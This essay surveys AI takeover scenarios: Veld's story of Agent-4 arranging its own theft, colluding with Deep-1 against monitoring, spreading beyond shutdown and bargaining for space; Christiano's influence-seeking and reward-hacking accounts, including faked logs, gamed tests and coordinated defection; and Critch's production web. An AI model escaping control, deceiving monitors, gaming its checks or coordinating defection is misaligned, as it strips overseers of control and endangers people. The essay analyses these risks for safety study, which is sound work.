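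Elaris has kept its AI reasoning in readable English and has fallen behind as a result. Using NeuroMorph's research, it builds Elara-3, which reasons in neuralese like its rivals but stays mostly loyal. Veld thinks more companies at the frontier make it more likely both that at least one gets alignment right and that at least one gets it badly wrong. He says Elaris succeeds partly because he is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team. The rest of the plot depends heavily on that optimism, since Elara-3 is the only powerful AI on people's side.

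### Agent-4 leaves before the shutdown order

Agent-4 appears in September 2027 and is hostile, as in AI 2027. It expects OpenBrain may catch it, so it prepares to leave. Copying itself out of the company would be a last resort, because it would then have little computing power, no allies and no excuse if somebody noticed. But Agent-4 does much of OpenBrain's cybersecurity work, and Chinese hackers often try to steal American models, so it lets the next attempt succeed without the hackers knowing they had help.

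The stolen copy goes to DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, whose own AI, Deep-1, already runs security and decides which experiments to do. Deep-1 is misaligned too. It gets around DeepCent's monitoring and talks to a few copies of Agent-4, and the two AIs agree to work together. Each would like to cooperate for now and betray the other later, so they mix hundreds of thousands of their copies throughout the company's work so that neither can seize power alone. Deep-1 improves so much that DeepCent renames it Deep-2.

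In the United States, the memo about Agent-4 leaks in October, as it does in *AI 2027*. NeuroMorph merges into Elaris, and the President orders Elara-3 and Agent-4 to test each other's alignment. For a week, isolated copies of both search each other's memories and set each other tasks. Elara-3 becomes confident, correctly, that Agent-4 is hostile. But Agent-4 has already removed the worst evidence from its logs, and it draws attention to whatever looks suspicious in Elara-3. The human experts can't be sure which AI is right, but they lean against Agent-4, and the White House decides that it can't keep running an AI that is "more likely than not to be misaligned".

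OpenBrain switches off its copies of Agent-4, but DeepCent still has its own. Deep-1 encourages Chinese experts to distrust the American tests, and they half believe that Washington shut Agent-4 down for refusing to serve American ambitions. They freeze their copies anyway, to be safe, but Agent-4 has already spread to cryptocurrency farms and small cloud providers around the world. On November 5 it leaks itself onto so many public sites that nobody can remove it.

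Agent-4 then writes to the leaders of several dozen countries. It offers to help them catch up with the United States and says that they can switch it off whenever they like. Washington threatens sanctions and offers countries a share of 15% of America's AI computing power if they let inspectors look for Agent-4 in their data centres. More than a dozen countries, including Russia, India and Brazil, refuse and start using Agent-4. It also helps criminal gangs, so that governments will want its help against crime. Soon it controls drone and missile targeting in many of these countries and has hidden access to other military software, though not to anyone's nuclear command systems. It also works with terrorist groups to make viruses.

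### Why they settle

Agent-4 and Deep-2 put their chance of taking over the world at only 10%, and most of that chance depends on getting countries to fight one another. Waiting won't improve their odds, because the government has moved most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris, where 300,000 AI researchers are improving Elara-3, which will soon be far ahead of both.

On December 4, Iranian drones hit an Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China warn of a nuclear response if America doesn't slow down. The United States destroys much of Iran's drone infrastructure but goes no further. Without a world war, Deep-2 and Agent-4 have lost their best opportunity. They secretly contact Elara-3 and offer to leave Earth alone in exchange for most of the rest of the universe. Deep-2 would get half, Agent-4 a quarter, and Elara-3 would manage the last quarter for the United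 States and its allies. Elara-3 reports the offer to the White House, which accepts.

| Party | What it could gain by force | Why it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-4 and Deep-2 | Everything, at odds of about 10% | Elara-3 will soon overtake them |
| The United States and Elara-3 | Probably everything | A war could kill vast numbers of people, and they might lose |
| China and other rivals of the US | A slower American program, at the risk of nuclear war | The treaty slows America without a war, and they don't know about the secret deal |

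In the simple model of an AI's choice from the first section, suppose all of space is worth 100 and defeat is worth 0, ignoring Earth. Without a deal, the two AIs expect to end up with almost nothing, so even a 10% chance of winning is worth fighting for. Once they are offered 75 without a fight, they should fight only if their chance of winning is above 75%.

By the same numbers, the United States gives away a lot. A 90% chance of keeping everything has an expected value of 90, but the United States accepts 25. According to Veld, the two AIs ask for more than their strength justifies because they know Elara-3 wants to avoid the deaths a war would cause and, like the people it represents, dislikes gambling with everything. The two AIs care less about the risk of destruction, which makes their threat believable. People also keep Earth, which may be most of what the public cares about.

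Kokotajlo isn't sure the bargain would happen. He says the United States might have kept racing and won everything, or there might have been a third world war. Upheaval followed by a grand treaty feels "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic" to him, but he takes it seriously because similar things happen quite often in the tabletop exercises his group runs.

Either side could still break the agreement once it was strong enough, so they need a way to enforce it. In public, the United States, China and several other countries sign an AI arms control treaty. At first they enforce it by switching off about 90% of the world's AI computing power and cutting the fast cables between the remaining chips. Meanwhile the three AIs design Consensus-1 to take over enforcement. It runs on new chips that can run nothing else, and by the end of 2028 it is on most of the world's AI chips. It also enforces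 the secret division of space, which only the highest levels of the US government know about.

Veld borrowed Consensus-1 from *AI 2027*. He first tried an ending without it, then one in which it protected many nations' interests, but both ran into problems. In the ending he kept, Consensus-1 keeps the deal. The Chinese government learns too late that Deep-2 has betrayed it, and falls. People settle a quarter of the universe.

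### Survival comes before victory

Agent-4 succeeds at two different things, about a year apart. First it makes itself impossible to switch off. People could perhaps have undone its escape in early October, when the only stolen copy was at DeepCent, but not after November 5. If the aim is escape from human control, the decisive defection moment falls between those two dates, and most of the people involved don't notice it. But an AI that nobody can delete may still be unable to win, and Agent-4 is at 10% a month later.

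Veld thinks that if Agent-4 and Deep-2 had had longer before Elara-3 overtook them, they would have kept using whatever kinds of attack are hardest to defend against and eventually taken over. On this view, a decisive moment of the usual kind was coming, but Elara-3, a stronger and loyal rival, arrived first. Rivalry alone would not have been enough to prevent a takeover, because Deep-1 was also Agent-4's rival and changed sides as soon as the two could talk.

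Consensus-1 still gives the AIs a decisive advantage, though they share it. People can't check its design for themselves, and if the three AIs had agreed to build in something worse, it's hard to see who could have removed it by the end of 2028. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the AI is secure at about the turn of 2028. Here, the rivalry delays that moment by about a year and turns it into a bargain. A few American officials approve the bargain on Elara-3's advice, and everybody else finds out later or not at all. The AIs are fairly sure, but not certain, that Consensus-1 will honour the division of space.

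By then, people know about the hospital deaths, the memo, the test results, Agent-4's letters to world leaders and the attack on the data centre. This is far more than the public learns in the race ending of *AI 2027*, and people respond better. Veld attributes the better response to early release, because job losses and the hospital deaths had already made the public and the government take AI seriously. But the Americans miss the second theft and the alliance inside DeepCent. When they order the shutdown, Agent-4 has been out of their reach for weeks.

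### Readers' objections

Several readers on the AI Futures Project blog doubted the deal. One asked how Agent-4 and Deep-2 could prove to Elara-3 that they had dangerous weapons while keeping them hidden. If they show too much, the United States can destroy them, and if they show too little, it has no reason to accept the deal. In the story, their message confirms what Elara-3 already suspects, but Veld doesn't explain how Elara-3 could check the details.

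The same reader asked why other countries would sign a treaty without knowing how it would work, and why America was giving up its lead. Veld's notes contain a partial answer. Foreign leaders think the treaty is much narrower than it is, the AIs can easily fool them, and the main alternative is war. This explanation is strongest for China, which takes its advice from Deep-2.

Another reader thought that the United States would never destroy a weapon as powerful as Agent-4 and would publicly pretend to shut it down while secretly keeping it. He also argued that the human overseers of Consensus-1 could not audit its decisions and could "only ratify them". If so, people lose their say in decisions even if all three AIs keep their promises. A third reader said the story gives too much weight to stolen models and ignores the likelihood that countries would attack chip factories.

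The objection that would change the plot most is that the public might not react as strongly as Veld describes. A reader in the AI Futures Project discussion cited a survey in which only 28% of respondents knew that ChatGPT works by predicting the next word. He expected people to forget four hospital deaths within days and guessed that an AI would have to accidentally kill about 10,000 people to cause the shift in Veld's scenario. If he is right, the October memo would soon drop out of the news, and OpenBrain might well keep running Agent-4. Veld does list a more competent government among his assumptions.

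### Later scenarios with several AIs

According to Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026), an article on a Hungarian science news site, Kokotajlo has since polled about 100 people at a talk, some 40% of whom worked at leading AI companies. He asked how far ahead a company would be when it had fully automated its own AI research, and how much of that lead it would give up for safety. The typical answers were a three-month lead, with one month given up. A show of hands isn't a careful survey, but three months is closer to Veld's assumption than to a lead that rivals couldn't challenge, unless AI is speeding up research as much as it does in *AI 2027*.

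The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends creating close rivals. Under its 2029 deal between the United States and China, all AI research becomes public and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. The countries also accept what the plan calls mutually assured compute destruction. Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* explains this as a way to stop a country that breaks the treaty from gaining a decisive advantage in computing power.

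In Veld's story, AIs design the system that enforces the treaty, whereas here people do most of the enforcement by tracking chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that the deal has to hold even if each side expects the other to cheat as hard as it can. The two countries would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate all existing ones, and put them in data centres that both can audit.

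People then choose when the decisive moment comes. ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」*, a Japanese article on the plan, describes a timetable in which AI stays at the level of top human experts until 2039 while researchers learn to train honest systems and verify that they are safe. From 2040 each generation of AI checks the next, and people gradually hand over infrastructure and military control. They would have had ten years to prepare, but the testing problem from the first section would remain. The plan is a recommendation, so it is weak evidence of how likely this outcome is.

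Christiano (2026) gave a darker account in November 2026. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, he warns that an out-of-control swarm of AI models could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027, and might succeed. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. His example is the Hugging Face hack of July 2026, in which agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computers running their own evaluation. He thinks a takeover attempt would follow almost the same course, except that these agents didn't see people as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely. The many AIs in his account are on the same side from the start, so their number adds to the danger, and nobody like Elara-3 bargains on people's behalf.

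## Christiano's "What failure looks like": a slow loss of control and a sudden break

Christiano was writing about many AIs turning on people together well before he put dates to the idea. In *What failure looks like*, published in March 2019, companies, police forces and governments already rely on AI for much of their work before anything goes badly wrong. He thinks failure will probably not match the usual picture of an AI catastrophe, in which one powerful, malicious system takes its makers by surprise and quickly gains a decisive advantage over everyone else.

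Christiano assumes that researchers have failed at intent alignment, which means building AI that tries to do what its operators want. His median expectation at the time was that they would solve it well enough to avoid a catastrophe, so the scenario describes a worse outcome than he expected.

In Part I, people gradually lose influence because AI gets better at reaching goals that are easy to measure. In Part II, some AIs have come to seek power, and the world of Part I suddenly breaks down. If AI progress is very fast, Christiano expects something closer to the usual picture of AI catastrophe, with much the same problems occurring inside one laboratory.

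### Getting what people can measure

Suppose a campaigner wants Bob to vote for Alice. She can try many messages, see which ones work, and send more of those. If she instead wants to help Bob work out whether voting for Alice would lead to the kind of society he wants, trial and error won't help her much, because nobody can quickly check whether Bob decided well. She has to understand what she is doing and why it should help.

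Christiano argues that machine learning will widen the gap between these two kinds of task. It can search through an enormous number of strategies for anything that people can score, and institutions already favour goals that are easy to measure. He gives examples of where this could lead:

| Who | The measure | Where it eventually leads |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Profit | Manipulating customers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft |
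| Investors | Growing wealth, and the sense of putting it to good use | Advisers who convince them that they have changed the world when they haven't |
| Police | Fewer complaints and a stronger sense of security | Hiding failures, suppressing complaints and coercing citizens |
| Legislators | Appearing to solve problems | Convincing stories that make real problems harder to see |

For a while, people fix these problems as they notice them. Suppose a police department rewards its AI for reducing complaints, and the AI makes it harder to complain. An inspector finds out, and the department adds a survey of residents and forbids the AI to contact anyone who has complained. These fixes work until the AI finds another way to look good.

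Eventually the arrangement becomes too complicated for inspectors to follow, so the department trains another AI to find faults in the first. But the department has to train the second AI on something measurable too, such as how satisfied the inspectors are with its reports. When people attempt a large reform, millions of systems pursuing simple goals work against it.

Christiano says there "may not be any discrete point" at which everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. People do get richer for a while. Experts can reasonably argue about whether the AIs' aims are any worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials, since the early stages resemble ordinary corporate lobbying. Much of the public has a vague sense that something is wrong, but the resulting reform movements are mostly badly aimed. A country that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. Good economic news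 is poor evidence that all is well, because the AIs are optimising partly for the appearance of prosperity.

No AI in Part I has to defect. Each one keeps doing roughly what its training rewarded, and people end up with little say over the future. There may well be a last date on which people could have changed course, but Christiano doesn't name one. He wrote in the comments that the period could look short to an onlooker, and that if there is a Dyson sphere (a vast structure around a star that collects its energy) in 2050, it isn't clear that anyone will care what happened in 2048 and 2049. The loss is slow compared with a coup, but it could take only a few years.

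### Why couldn't people change course?

The weakest point in Part I is the step from "AI pursues the wrong goals" to "people can't fix it". Sam Clarke raised this in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (2020). Because AI doesn't kill everyone in Part I, he argued, the scenario is an existential risk only if the world gets stuck in a bad state, and Christiano's essay doesn't make clear why it would. Clarke proposed five ways this could happen, including people growing too dependent on the systems to do without them and opposition to attempts to take influence back.

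One critic has replied that the most serious of these mechanisms only work if the AIs seek power. YouTube's recommendation system began by maximising clicks, and the company could later change it to learn from people's feedback as well because the software didn't resist. If AI remains like that, people might correct many bad measures after adopting them. A reader of the original essay argued that people could also use more capable AI to improve their own reasoning, so human judgement wouldn't have to fall so far behind.

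The economist Robin Hanson raised a broader objection in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, a post on his blog, Overcoming Bias. Economists have long studied the principal-agent problem, in which somebody hires an agent but can't see everything the agent knows or does. The agent can exploit this to earn extra pay, called an agency rent, and the employer gets less than she wanted. Hanson expects these losses to grow roughly in line with the value of the work. If AI does twice as much for people, they lose about twice as much to its self-serving behaviour but are still better off than before. Christiano's scenario requires the losses to outgrow the gains until people are far worse off, and Hanson knows of no support for this in the principal-agent research.

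He adds that economists' models usually assume perfectly rational agents, yet even these usually take only a modest amount for themselves. He asks readers to imagine a twelve-year-old king who needs people to run his kingdom. It is far from obvious that the boy would do worse with cleverer advisers.

Carlier and Davidson examined this objection in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* and concluded that the economic findings don't transfer easily to AI. The models rarely consider agents more intelligent than their employers, their results are very sensitive to small changes in the assumptions, and agency rents capture only part of what people fear from AI. Hanson still puts the burden of proof in a reasonable place. But his own list of what makes agents harder to manage includes hidden actions and agents who can easily coordinate. A child king also has courts, rival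 advisers and relatives to protect him, while people in Part I would increasingly rely on AI for that protection too.

### How training could favour influence-seeking systems

An influence-seeking system behaves in ways that tend to increase its own power. Christiano gives organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth as existing examples. He counts control of an army as a central case of influence, and admitted in the comments that the word "influence" probably gives people the wrong idea.

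Developers could produce such a system by accident. Training searches through huge numbers of policies, or ways of choosing what to do, and keeps adjusting those that score well. A policy that understands its situation and seeks power for some purpose of its own will score well, because good performance gets an AI deployed and trusted with more. A policy whose only goal is to do the job will also score well, so developers can't tell the two apart by their scores.

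Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking AI. Many different goals could lead an AI to seek influence, while the goal its developers intended is a much narrower target. But training changes successful policies gradually, so a policy may already be doing roughly the right thing before it is sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. If it still understands the goal imperfectly once it is that sophisticated, making it slightly more influence-seeking could raise its score as much as slightly improving its understanding. He finds it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers tried hard to avoid it.

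A reader objected by pointing to an AI that played a boat-racing game and collected as many power-ups as it could instead of finishing the race as its developers intended. If doing the intended task well were the best way to gain influence, the reader argued, the AI should have finished the race to keep its developers happy. Christiano replied that he worries mostly about influence-seeking that arises inside a system through selection, and less about a system that is given a goal and works out that influence would help. The boat example isn't strong evidence for either side, because Christiano's argument applies only to AIs that understand the world well enough to know who is judging them.

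Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has since made the selection argument more precise. It uses a causal diagram to assess how far an AI's actions would lead to that AI having influence once it is in use. Training favours motives that lead to more of this influence. For example, it favours an AI that competently pursues as many paperclips as possible in the long run, because having influence later would let the AI make more paperclips.

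But harmless motives could pass the same test. *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), by Redwood Research, describes three families of motives that fit training equally well. Fitness-seekers want influence in deployment itself, or something that leads closely to it. Schemers want something that influence would bring them, like the paperclips. Kludges are mixtures of other motives that happen to add up to the same behaviour. An AI's success under this kind of selection therefore doesn't show that it is plotting anything. A clean result at launch wouldn't rule out later plotting either. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, also by Redwood Research, argues that fitness-seekers that start out selfish and unambitious could develop coordinated, long-term aims during deployment, for example through shared context.

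### Why automated defences have the same weakness

Christiano argues that attempts to suppress influence-seeking behaviour, which he calls "immune systems", work only while the defender has some knowledge advantage over the influence-seeker. If a bank gives more responsibility to AIs that seem honest and straightforward, then seeming honest becomes the best way for an AI to get responsibility. A careless test can make things worse, because an influence-seeker will try to pass whatever test the bank sets.

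Once AIs can outthink human inspectors, the bank needs AI inspectors. It has to train them and keep the ones that perform well, which is how it chose the AIs they inspect. An influence-seeking inspector would also perform well, and it could let other systems through or use its position to gain influence.

The argument doesn't depend on the details of present-day machine learning. Christiano thinks it applies just as much to engineers who keep adjusting an automated company until it makes more money. People might reduce the danger by building AI out of parts they understand, instead of training the whole system on its final results. But once influence-seekers exist, a messy economy with many interacting systems gives them more ways to gain influence.

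### The point at which society can no longer recover

At first, influence-seeking systems gain influence mostly by being useful and looking harmless. They make money for their owners, try to help people feel happy, and give sensible policy advice so that officials will consult them more. Some still fail badly. An automated company may disappear with the money, or a police system may start seizing resources and defend itself when people notice and try to switch it off.

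People probably understand the general danger, but its size is hard to judge, and reducing it may be expensive. They may not act until they get a clear warning shot, and if they are good at stopping small failures, they may never have a medium-sized one to warn them.

Christiano writes that eventually "we could not recover from a correlated automation failure." At this point, influence-seeking systems stop behaving as their owners intended, even though their goals and abilities need not have changed. An AI that broke the rules earlier could expect people to repair the damage and replace it, but now it can expect to keep what it takes, and it cares more about its position after the catastrophe than about getting along with existing institutions. In the simple model from the first section, only the chance of success, p, has gone up, and people may have raised it by automating one more power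 grid.

A rough calculation with invented numbers illustrates this. Suppose each failing system causes r others to fail on average. If r is below 1, a shock that knocks out n systems leads to a total of n + nr + nr² + … = n/(1 − r) failures. Suppose also that people can repair only a certain number of failures before the damage is permanent.

| Situation | Knocked out at first (n) | Further failures per failure (r) | Total failures | People can repair | Recovery? |
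|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early use of AI | 5 | 0.5 | 10 | 40 | Yes |
| Heavy dependence, calm year | 5 | 0.8 | 25 | 30 | Yes |
| Heavy dependence, war | 10 | 0.8 | 50 | 15 | No |
| Still heavier dependence, calm year | 5 | 0.9 | 50 | 20 | No |

The AIs can be identical in all four rows, which differ in how much people rely on the AIs, how tightly the AIs are connected, and how many people still know how to do the work by hand. The war row shows why Christiano expects an unrecoverable failure to happen during a crisis. As dependence grows, society will reach a point where it could still recover in a calm year but not in a crisis.

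The calculation covers only failures that spread by accident. An influence-seeking system has a reason to join in if it sees that people can't recover, and this raises r. If r reaches 1, the formula no longer gives a limit, and the failures keep spreading until no connected systems are left.

Christiano describes the cascade roughly like this:

1. Something outside the AIs goes wrong, such as a conflict between states, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack.
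2. A few automated systems go off the rails in response.
3. Their failures make the original disturbance larger, so more systems face conditions that their training didn't prepare them for.
4. Those systems start to fail as well. Frightened people make mistakes, and the incentives that normally keep institutions working break down.
5. When the crisis ends, powerful influence-seeking systems remain, and they are probably too sophisticated for people to get rid of.

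People may not be able to tell this from an ordinary breakdown of a complicated system while it is happening. It could also look like a war, since many people are likely to sympathise with the AIs. Christiano thinks the main difference is what happens afterwards. Engineers can restore power after a normal blackout, but here the systems they would need to replace can resist.

### When leaders find that nobody follows their orders

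Christiano also thinks people could lose control in much the same way without any open catastrophe. As police forces, government offices and armies become more automated, their leaders depend on a complicated system. A general might give an order that is not carried out. The government might then panic and respond forcefully, but the response has to go through the same kind of system and may fail in the same way.

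Up to that day, the leaders might have seen nothing wrong. If the AIs had no objection to earlier orders, they would have carried them out just as obedient AIs would. Leaders would learn from the ignored order that they had lost control, but not when they had lost it. Christiano adds that influence-seekers could bring about similar bloodless revolutions by legal means, or through manipulation and deception.

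Part II contains a decisive defection moment, but the defector is a population of systems rather than a single one. Any one of them might lose if it acted alone, but as a group they have what Carlsmith calls a short-term correlation advantage.

The date of the decisive moment depends on society as much as on the AIs. In *AI 2027*, it comes when Agent-5 is so capable and trusted that nobody can stop it. In Part II, two countries with identical AIs could reach it years apart if only one of them kept manual controls and trained staff. Christiano thinks people would need to make an explicit, large-scale effort to reduce their dependence on fragile machines, which could be very expensive.

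It is hard to tell from Christiano's description whether a real country has passed the threshold. One reader, who returned to the essay for examples of influence-seeking systems, found it "all very vague". The reader asked whether AIs would need to control armies or basic infrastructure before a failure became irrecoverable, and was unsure how well they would have to cooperate to stop people from dealing with them one at a time. This vagueness made the reader less confident in the scenario. The same discussion included an objection that the most influential AIs would have the most to lose from a catastrophe, and an exchange with Carl Shulman about whether readers had missed the robot armies. Christiano had written that any precise picture of a catastrophe is bound to be very unlikely.

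### The 2021 story: a break without influence-seekers

In 2021 Christiano published a longer story that describes the world of Part I in more detail and ends much worse. In it, alignment is somewhat harder than he expects, society is more competent than he expects, and things still turn out worse than he expects. He put it at about the 10th to 20th percentile on each of these. The AIs try to make the world look good to people, because their training rewarded this, and they have no secret goals of their own.

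AI runs factories, shipping and investment, and soon people can no longer judge its decisions, only the results. The first problems are easy to spot. A financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to produce an excellent quarterly report that doesn't match any real revenue. In a war game, drones defending a city let the enemy take it and tamper with the city's communications so that everything looks fine.

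People respond sensibly to each of these. They train the AIs on what investigators eventually find, so that a fraud discovered later counts heavily against the AI that committed it. They audit the auditors and add cameras and satellites, and this works well for a long time. Meanwhile the economy becomes harder to understand. People could still shut it all down, but a country that did so alone would have no hope of defending itself.

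Later, people train some AIs to look for danger, and these always find something frightening. Other AIs investigate and report that there is no problem. Eventually nobody can tell real warnings from false ones. Then the systems for detecting problems break down completely, and no report shows it. Machines hack or destroy the sensors, seize data centres, and replace the training data with images that show perfect news forever. They stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

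The story changes the picture in Part I, because AIs that only pursue good measurements also end up taking control by force, even without the hidden goals of Part II. It also has a decisive moment, when the AIs could first take over, undetected, everything that reports on them. Adding sensors only delays this moment by giving the AIs more to control. People get many warnings before the end and respond well, and their repairs make further visible failures rare.

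A reader asked why some security AI wouldn't expose the plan to earn a large reward. Christiano answered that the plan would have to consist of steps that don't look clearly bad to people even after somebody has pointed out all the catches. He said this was one of the big ways the story was more pessimistic than his default view. He also guessed that it would take between 3 and 30 years to go from a somewhat strange world to the most extreme changes. The story assumes about three, and he thought it would be much less frightening if people had longer.

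### The 2023 talk: each AI watches the others

Christiano returned to the subject in February 2023 in a talk called *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*. Again, AI is everywhere before anything bad happens. It writes most code, runs data centres, handles complicated lawsuits and would fight any war. Since people can't follow what it does, other AIs do most of the monitoring. If all these systems wanted to disempower humanity, Christiano thinks they would probably succeed. He says this is also true in his optimistic futures, where people don't let things get that far until they are confident the AIs wouldn't try. He thought that if every deep learning system had turned on people at the time of the talk, people would probably have been fine.

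He gives two reasons why AIs might want to take over. One is much the same as the 2019 influence-seeking argument. The other is reward hacking, in which an AI gets a high score by interfering with how people measure its work. A coding AI might flatter its users, write code that fools simple tests, fake the logs, or break into a server to hide its errors. In the extreme case, the AIs take control of the scoring, as the copies of Alex do in Cotra's story.

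People would find the smaller tricks and penalize the AI for them. Cotra expects these corrections to teach an AI what its evaluators can catch, but Christiano thought they might teach it to be honest instead. He thought both routes to misalignment were plausible, with chances in the tens of percent. If reward hacking can lead to a takeover, then training on measurable results, the problem in Part I, can produce the sudden break in Part II.

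He also explains why many AIs might defect at the same time. If only one misbehaves, the others stop it or report it to people, so each AI has to consider what the rest will do. Suppose there are 100 equally powerful AIs, a takeover needs 60 of them, and each will join if it sees more than a 20% chance of success. None has a reason to act if they all expect the others to stay loyal, but every one of them will join if they all expect the others to. Either expectation is self-fulfilling, so the same AIs could stay peaceful for years or take over at any time.

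Christiano compares an AI takeover to a human revolt or coup, and describes several ways it could begin. A war could make it harder for people to notice and correct bad behaviour. A few AIs could start acting strangely, which would make a takeover look more likely to the others. More would then join as the world became stranger. AIs could also tell one another that the time has come to act. The easier it would be for them to win together, the fewer have to act before the rest follow, and the less stable the peace is.

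In the 2019 account, AI systems defect when society can no longer recover. In the talk, a takeover could become possible and then not happen for a long time, because no AI expects the others to join. It is harder to say when defection "would succeed" in that case, because success depends on how many AIs try. A single AI acting alone may never be able to succeed, even if all the AIs acting together could have done so long ago.

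People might see almost nothing during that time. Someone in the audience asked whether AIs might take over one country first, such as North Korea. Christiano thought it more likely that AIs would do strange things on a small scale, for example because some of them wanted to control their own computer for 30 seconds. He said failures like these would be great evidence. But like Cotra, he worried that if developers simply trained AIs not to repeat them, the AIs might learn to try something much bigger next time.

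### Smooth decline or sudden break?

EleutherAI's recent *Dynamical models of AI governability* models both of Christiano's concerns quantitatively. It divides the AI labour that goes into building new AI into cooperative and uncooperative work. Uncooperative work tends to make later systems harder to oversee and correct. In the model, cooperative developers sometimes produce uncooperative AI by accident. People and cooperative AIs improve monitoring, while uncooperative AIs get better at evading it.

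Under EleutherAI's central estimates, uncooperative work starts at 5% of the total and eventually settles at about 25%. The group treats anything above 10% as high risk, though it calls that threshold somewhat arbitrary. The share would stay just under 10% if accidental production were half as common as estimated, or if detecting and fixing problems worked three to six times better. These would be large improvements, but the estimates suggest that relying on AI doesn't automatically make defenders lose.

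EleutherAI finds no single event at which people hand over control. Among the simulated futures in which uncooperative work exceeds 20%, half pass that level within about 1.4 years of the point at which AI contributes as much to AI development as people do. The fastest quarter pass it within about five months. This fits Christiano's remark that the slow part of the story could look short from outside.

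The result is weaker evidence against a sudden break. EleutherAI acknowledges that its curves are smooth partly because of how it built the model, for instance by assuming a constant rate of accidental production. It also considers the model less informative once uncooperative work passes 10%, because uncooperative AIs in the model can't attack or capture cooperative ones. The model therefore can't represent a few systems turning and others following, as in Part II.

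## Competition removes human control without a takeover: the production web and gradual disempowerment

In Christiano's scenario, the slow loss of control ends in a sudden break because some of the systems that run society seek power. In March 2021 the AI researcher Andrew Critch argued that competition could take control away from people even if no system sought power. His post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* contains several stories in which humanity dies out without any single person, company or machine being the cause.

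### Processes that continue whoever takes part

A robust agent-agnostic process involves many agents and tends to run its course regardless of which agent carries out each step. Critch's example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one of them, the others keep going and she hurries to catch up. Different people lead at different times, and the group still arrives. Changing the whole group's mind may even be easier than persuading one member not to go.

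War and economic competition are Critch's main examples. Two hostile countries may each threaten massive retaliation to deter the other, and the danger remains when either changes its leaders or replaces its officers with software. In an economy, firms that automate quickly take business from firms that don't. The order in which firms automate, or in which managers and engineers lose their jobs, makes little difference. Critch compares competition to a control loop, a mechanism like a thermostat that keeps a system on course. A firm that slows down to keep people involved falls behind the others, and production keeps getting faster.

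If he is right, aligning or shutting down one AI or one company won't stop the process, because another will take over its part. He would try to reduce the competitive pressure as well as give AIs better motives. He doesn't think all such processes are harmful, and supports a proposal for organisations to compete at finding good ways to regulate AI.

### The slow Production Web

Critch's main story begins when researchers publish an algorithm that combines language skills with planning. Software companies use it to build management assistants, which study a firm's accounts, messages and office relationships and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers soon find that the software can run their staff directly and settle disputes. Firms that don't use it fall behind.

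The most automated firms start trading mainly with one another because they negotiate and deliver faster than anyone else. They include suppliers of materials, builders, utilities and manufacturers whose robots can make almost anything. Together they form what Critch calls a production web, which can operate without outside input. One of the firms develops an engineering assistant that can improve the management assistant. Within a few years, software and robots have replaced nearly all the workers, who leave with generous retirement packages. The firms find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, so regulators no longer have a paper trail to audit.

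Most people are doing well at this point, because goods are plentiful and very cheap. Nobody can make a legal case against the companies, since competition law is based on whether consumers are worse off. But even the companies' own boards can't tell whether the companies are serving people or just keeping them content.

Eventually everyone realizes that the companies are pursuing objectives that don't include human survival. By then their facilities are so widespread, well defended and necessary to daily life that people "are unable to stop them from operating". The companies no longer need to keep people happy, and less and less of what they do benefits anyone. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen gradually run out, until people can't survive.

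Critch retells the story with different details and the same ending. In one version, engineering is automated before management. In another, banks automate to keep the companies' business, and governments demand detailed reports. Some countries then relax their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries have to follow or lose influence. Some citizens ask their governments to shut the companies down, but no government does, because it would mean a civil war.

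### The fast versions

Critch also tells two kinds of fast story. In one, *Flash War*, two countries build AI systems to watch each other's weapons. In the first version the systems retaliate automatically, and in the second, people watch the results and have orders to retaliate. In both versions, one system malfunctions and the war kills everyone. A more reliable detector would reduce the danger, but the policy of answering a threat with a threat is also part of the cause.

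In the other fast story, a Production Web forms in about a year. A fictional company releases a digital currency along with free bargaining software. Developers use these to build decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), software entities that hold their own money and make contracts. By day 90 many DAOs can predict human institutions extremely reliably, and by day 150 they have deals with almost every major company. The DAOs also run anonymous news sites that shape public opinion. By the end of the first year they are building 100,000 free houses a day and giving cars and yachts to homeowners who might otherwise ask for regulation.

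At the start of the second year, a DAO persuades every nuclear-armed country to give up its weapons, after armed drones visit some of their leaders. Three DAOs then begin to cover the Earth with factories that build more factories. The DAOs divide the planet among themselves to avoid a war, and people run out of what they need to live.

A reader of the post argued that only the fast stories contain a treacherous turn, and that the slow stories require people to stay uncoordinated for years despite having reasons to act and chances to shut the systems down. The reader therefore thought the fast stories were more certain to happen once their starting conditions were in place.

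This is only partly true of Critch's examples. The DAO story has a moment when the machines first threaten people openly, though the DAOs may have been able to win some months earlier. *Flash War* is just as sudden, but no AI in it turns against anyone.

| Story | Closest thing to a defector | When people can no longer recover | What people could notice first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Production Web | The network of companies as a whole | Some time before everyone sees the danger; no date given | Firms that trade without people, audits that reveal little, and confused boards |
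| DAO story | The DAOs | Probably by the nuclear deal, early in the second year | A fast-growing share of business deals made through DAOs |
| *Flash War* | None | When the retaliation begins | Two countries that rely on threats and automated warnings |

Critch doesn't propose any of these signs as measurements. Executives and intelligence agencies notice the spread of the DAOs in time to worry about it, but most people see only free houses and good news. In the slow story, people could also count how many deals involve no human. That figure would show that people were losing control, but not that the companies meant them harm.

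### Would an aligned company still serve its shareholders?

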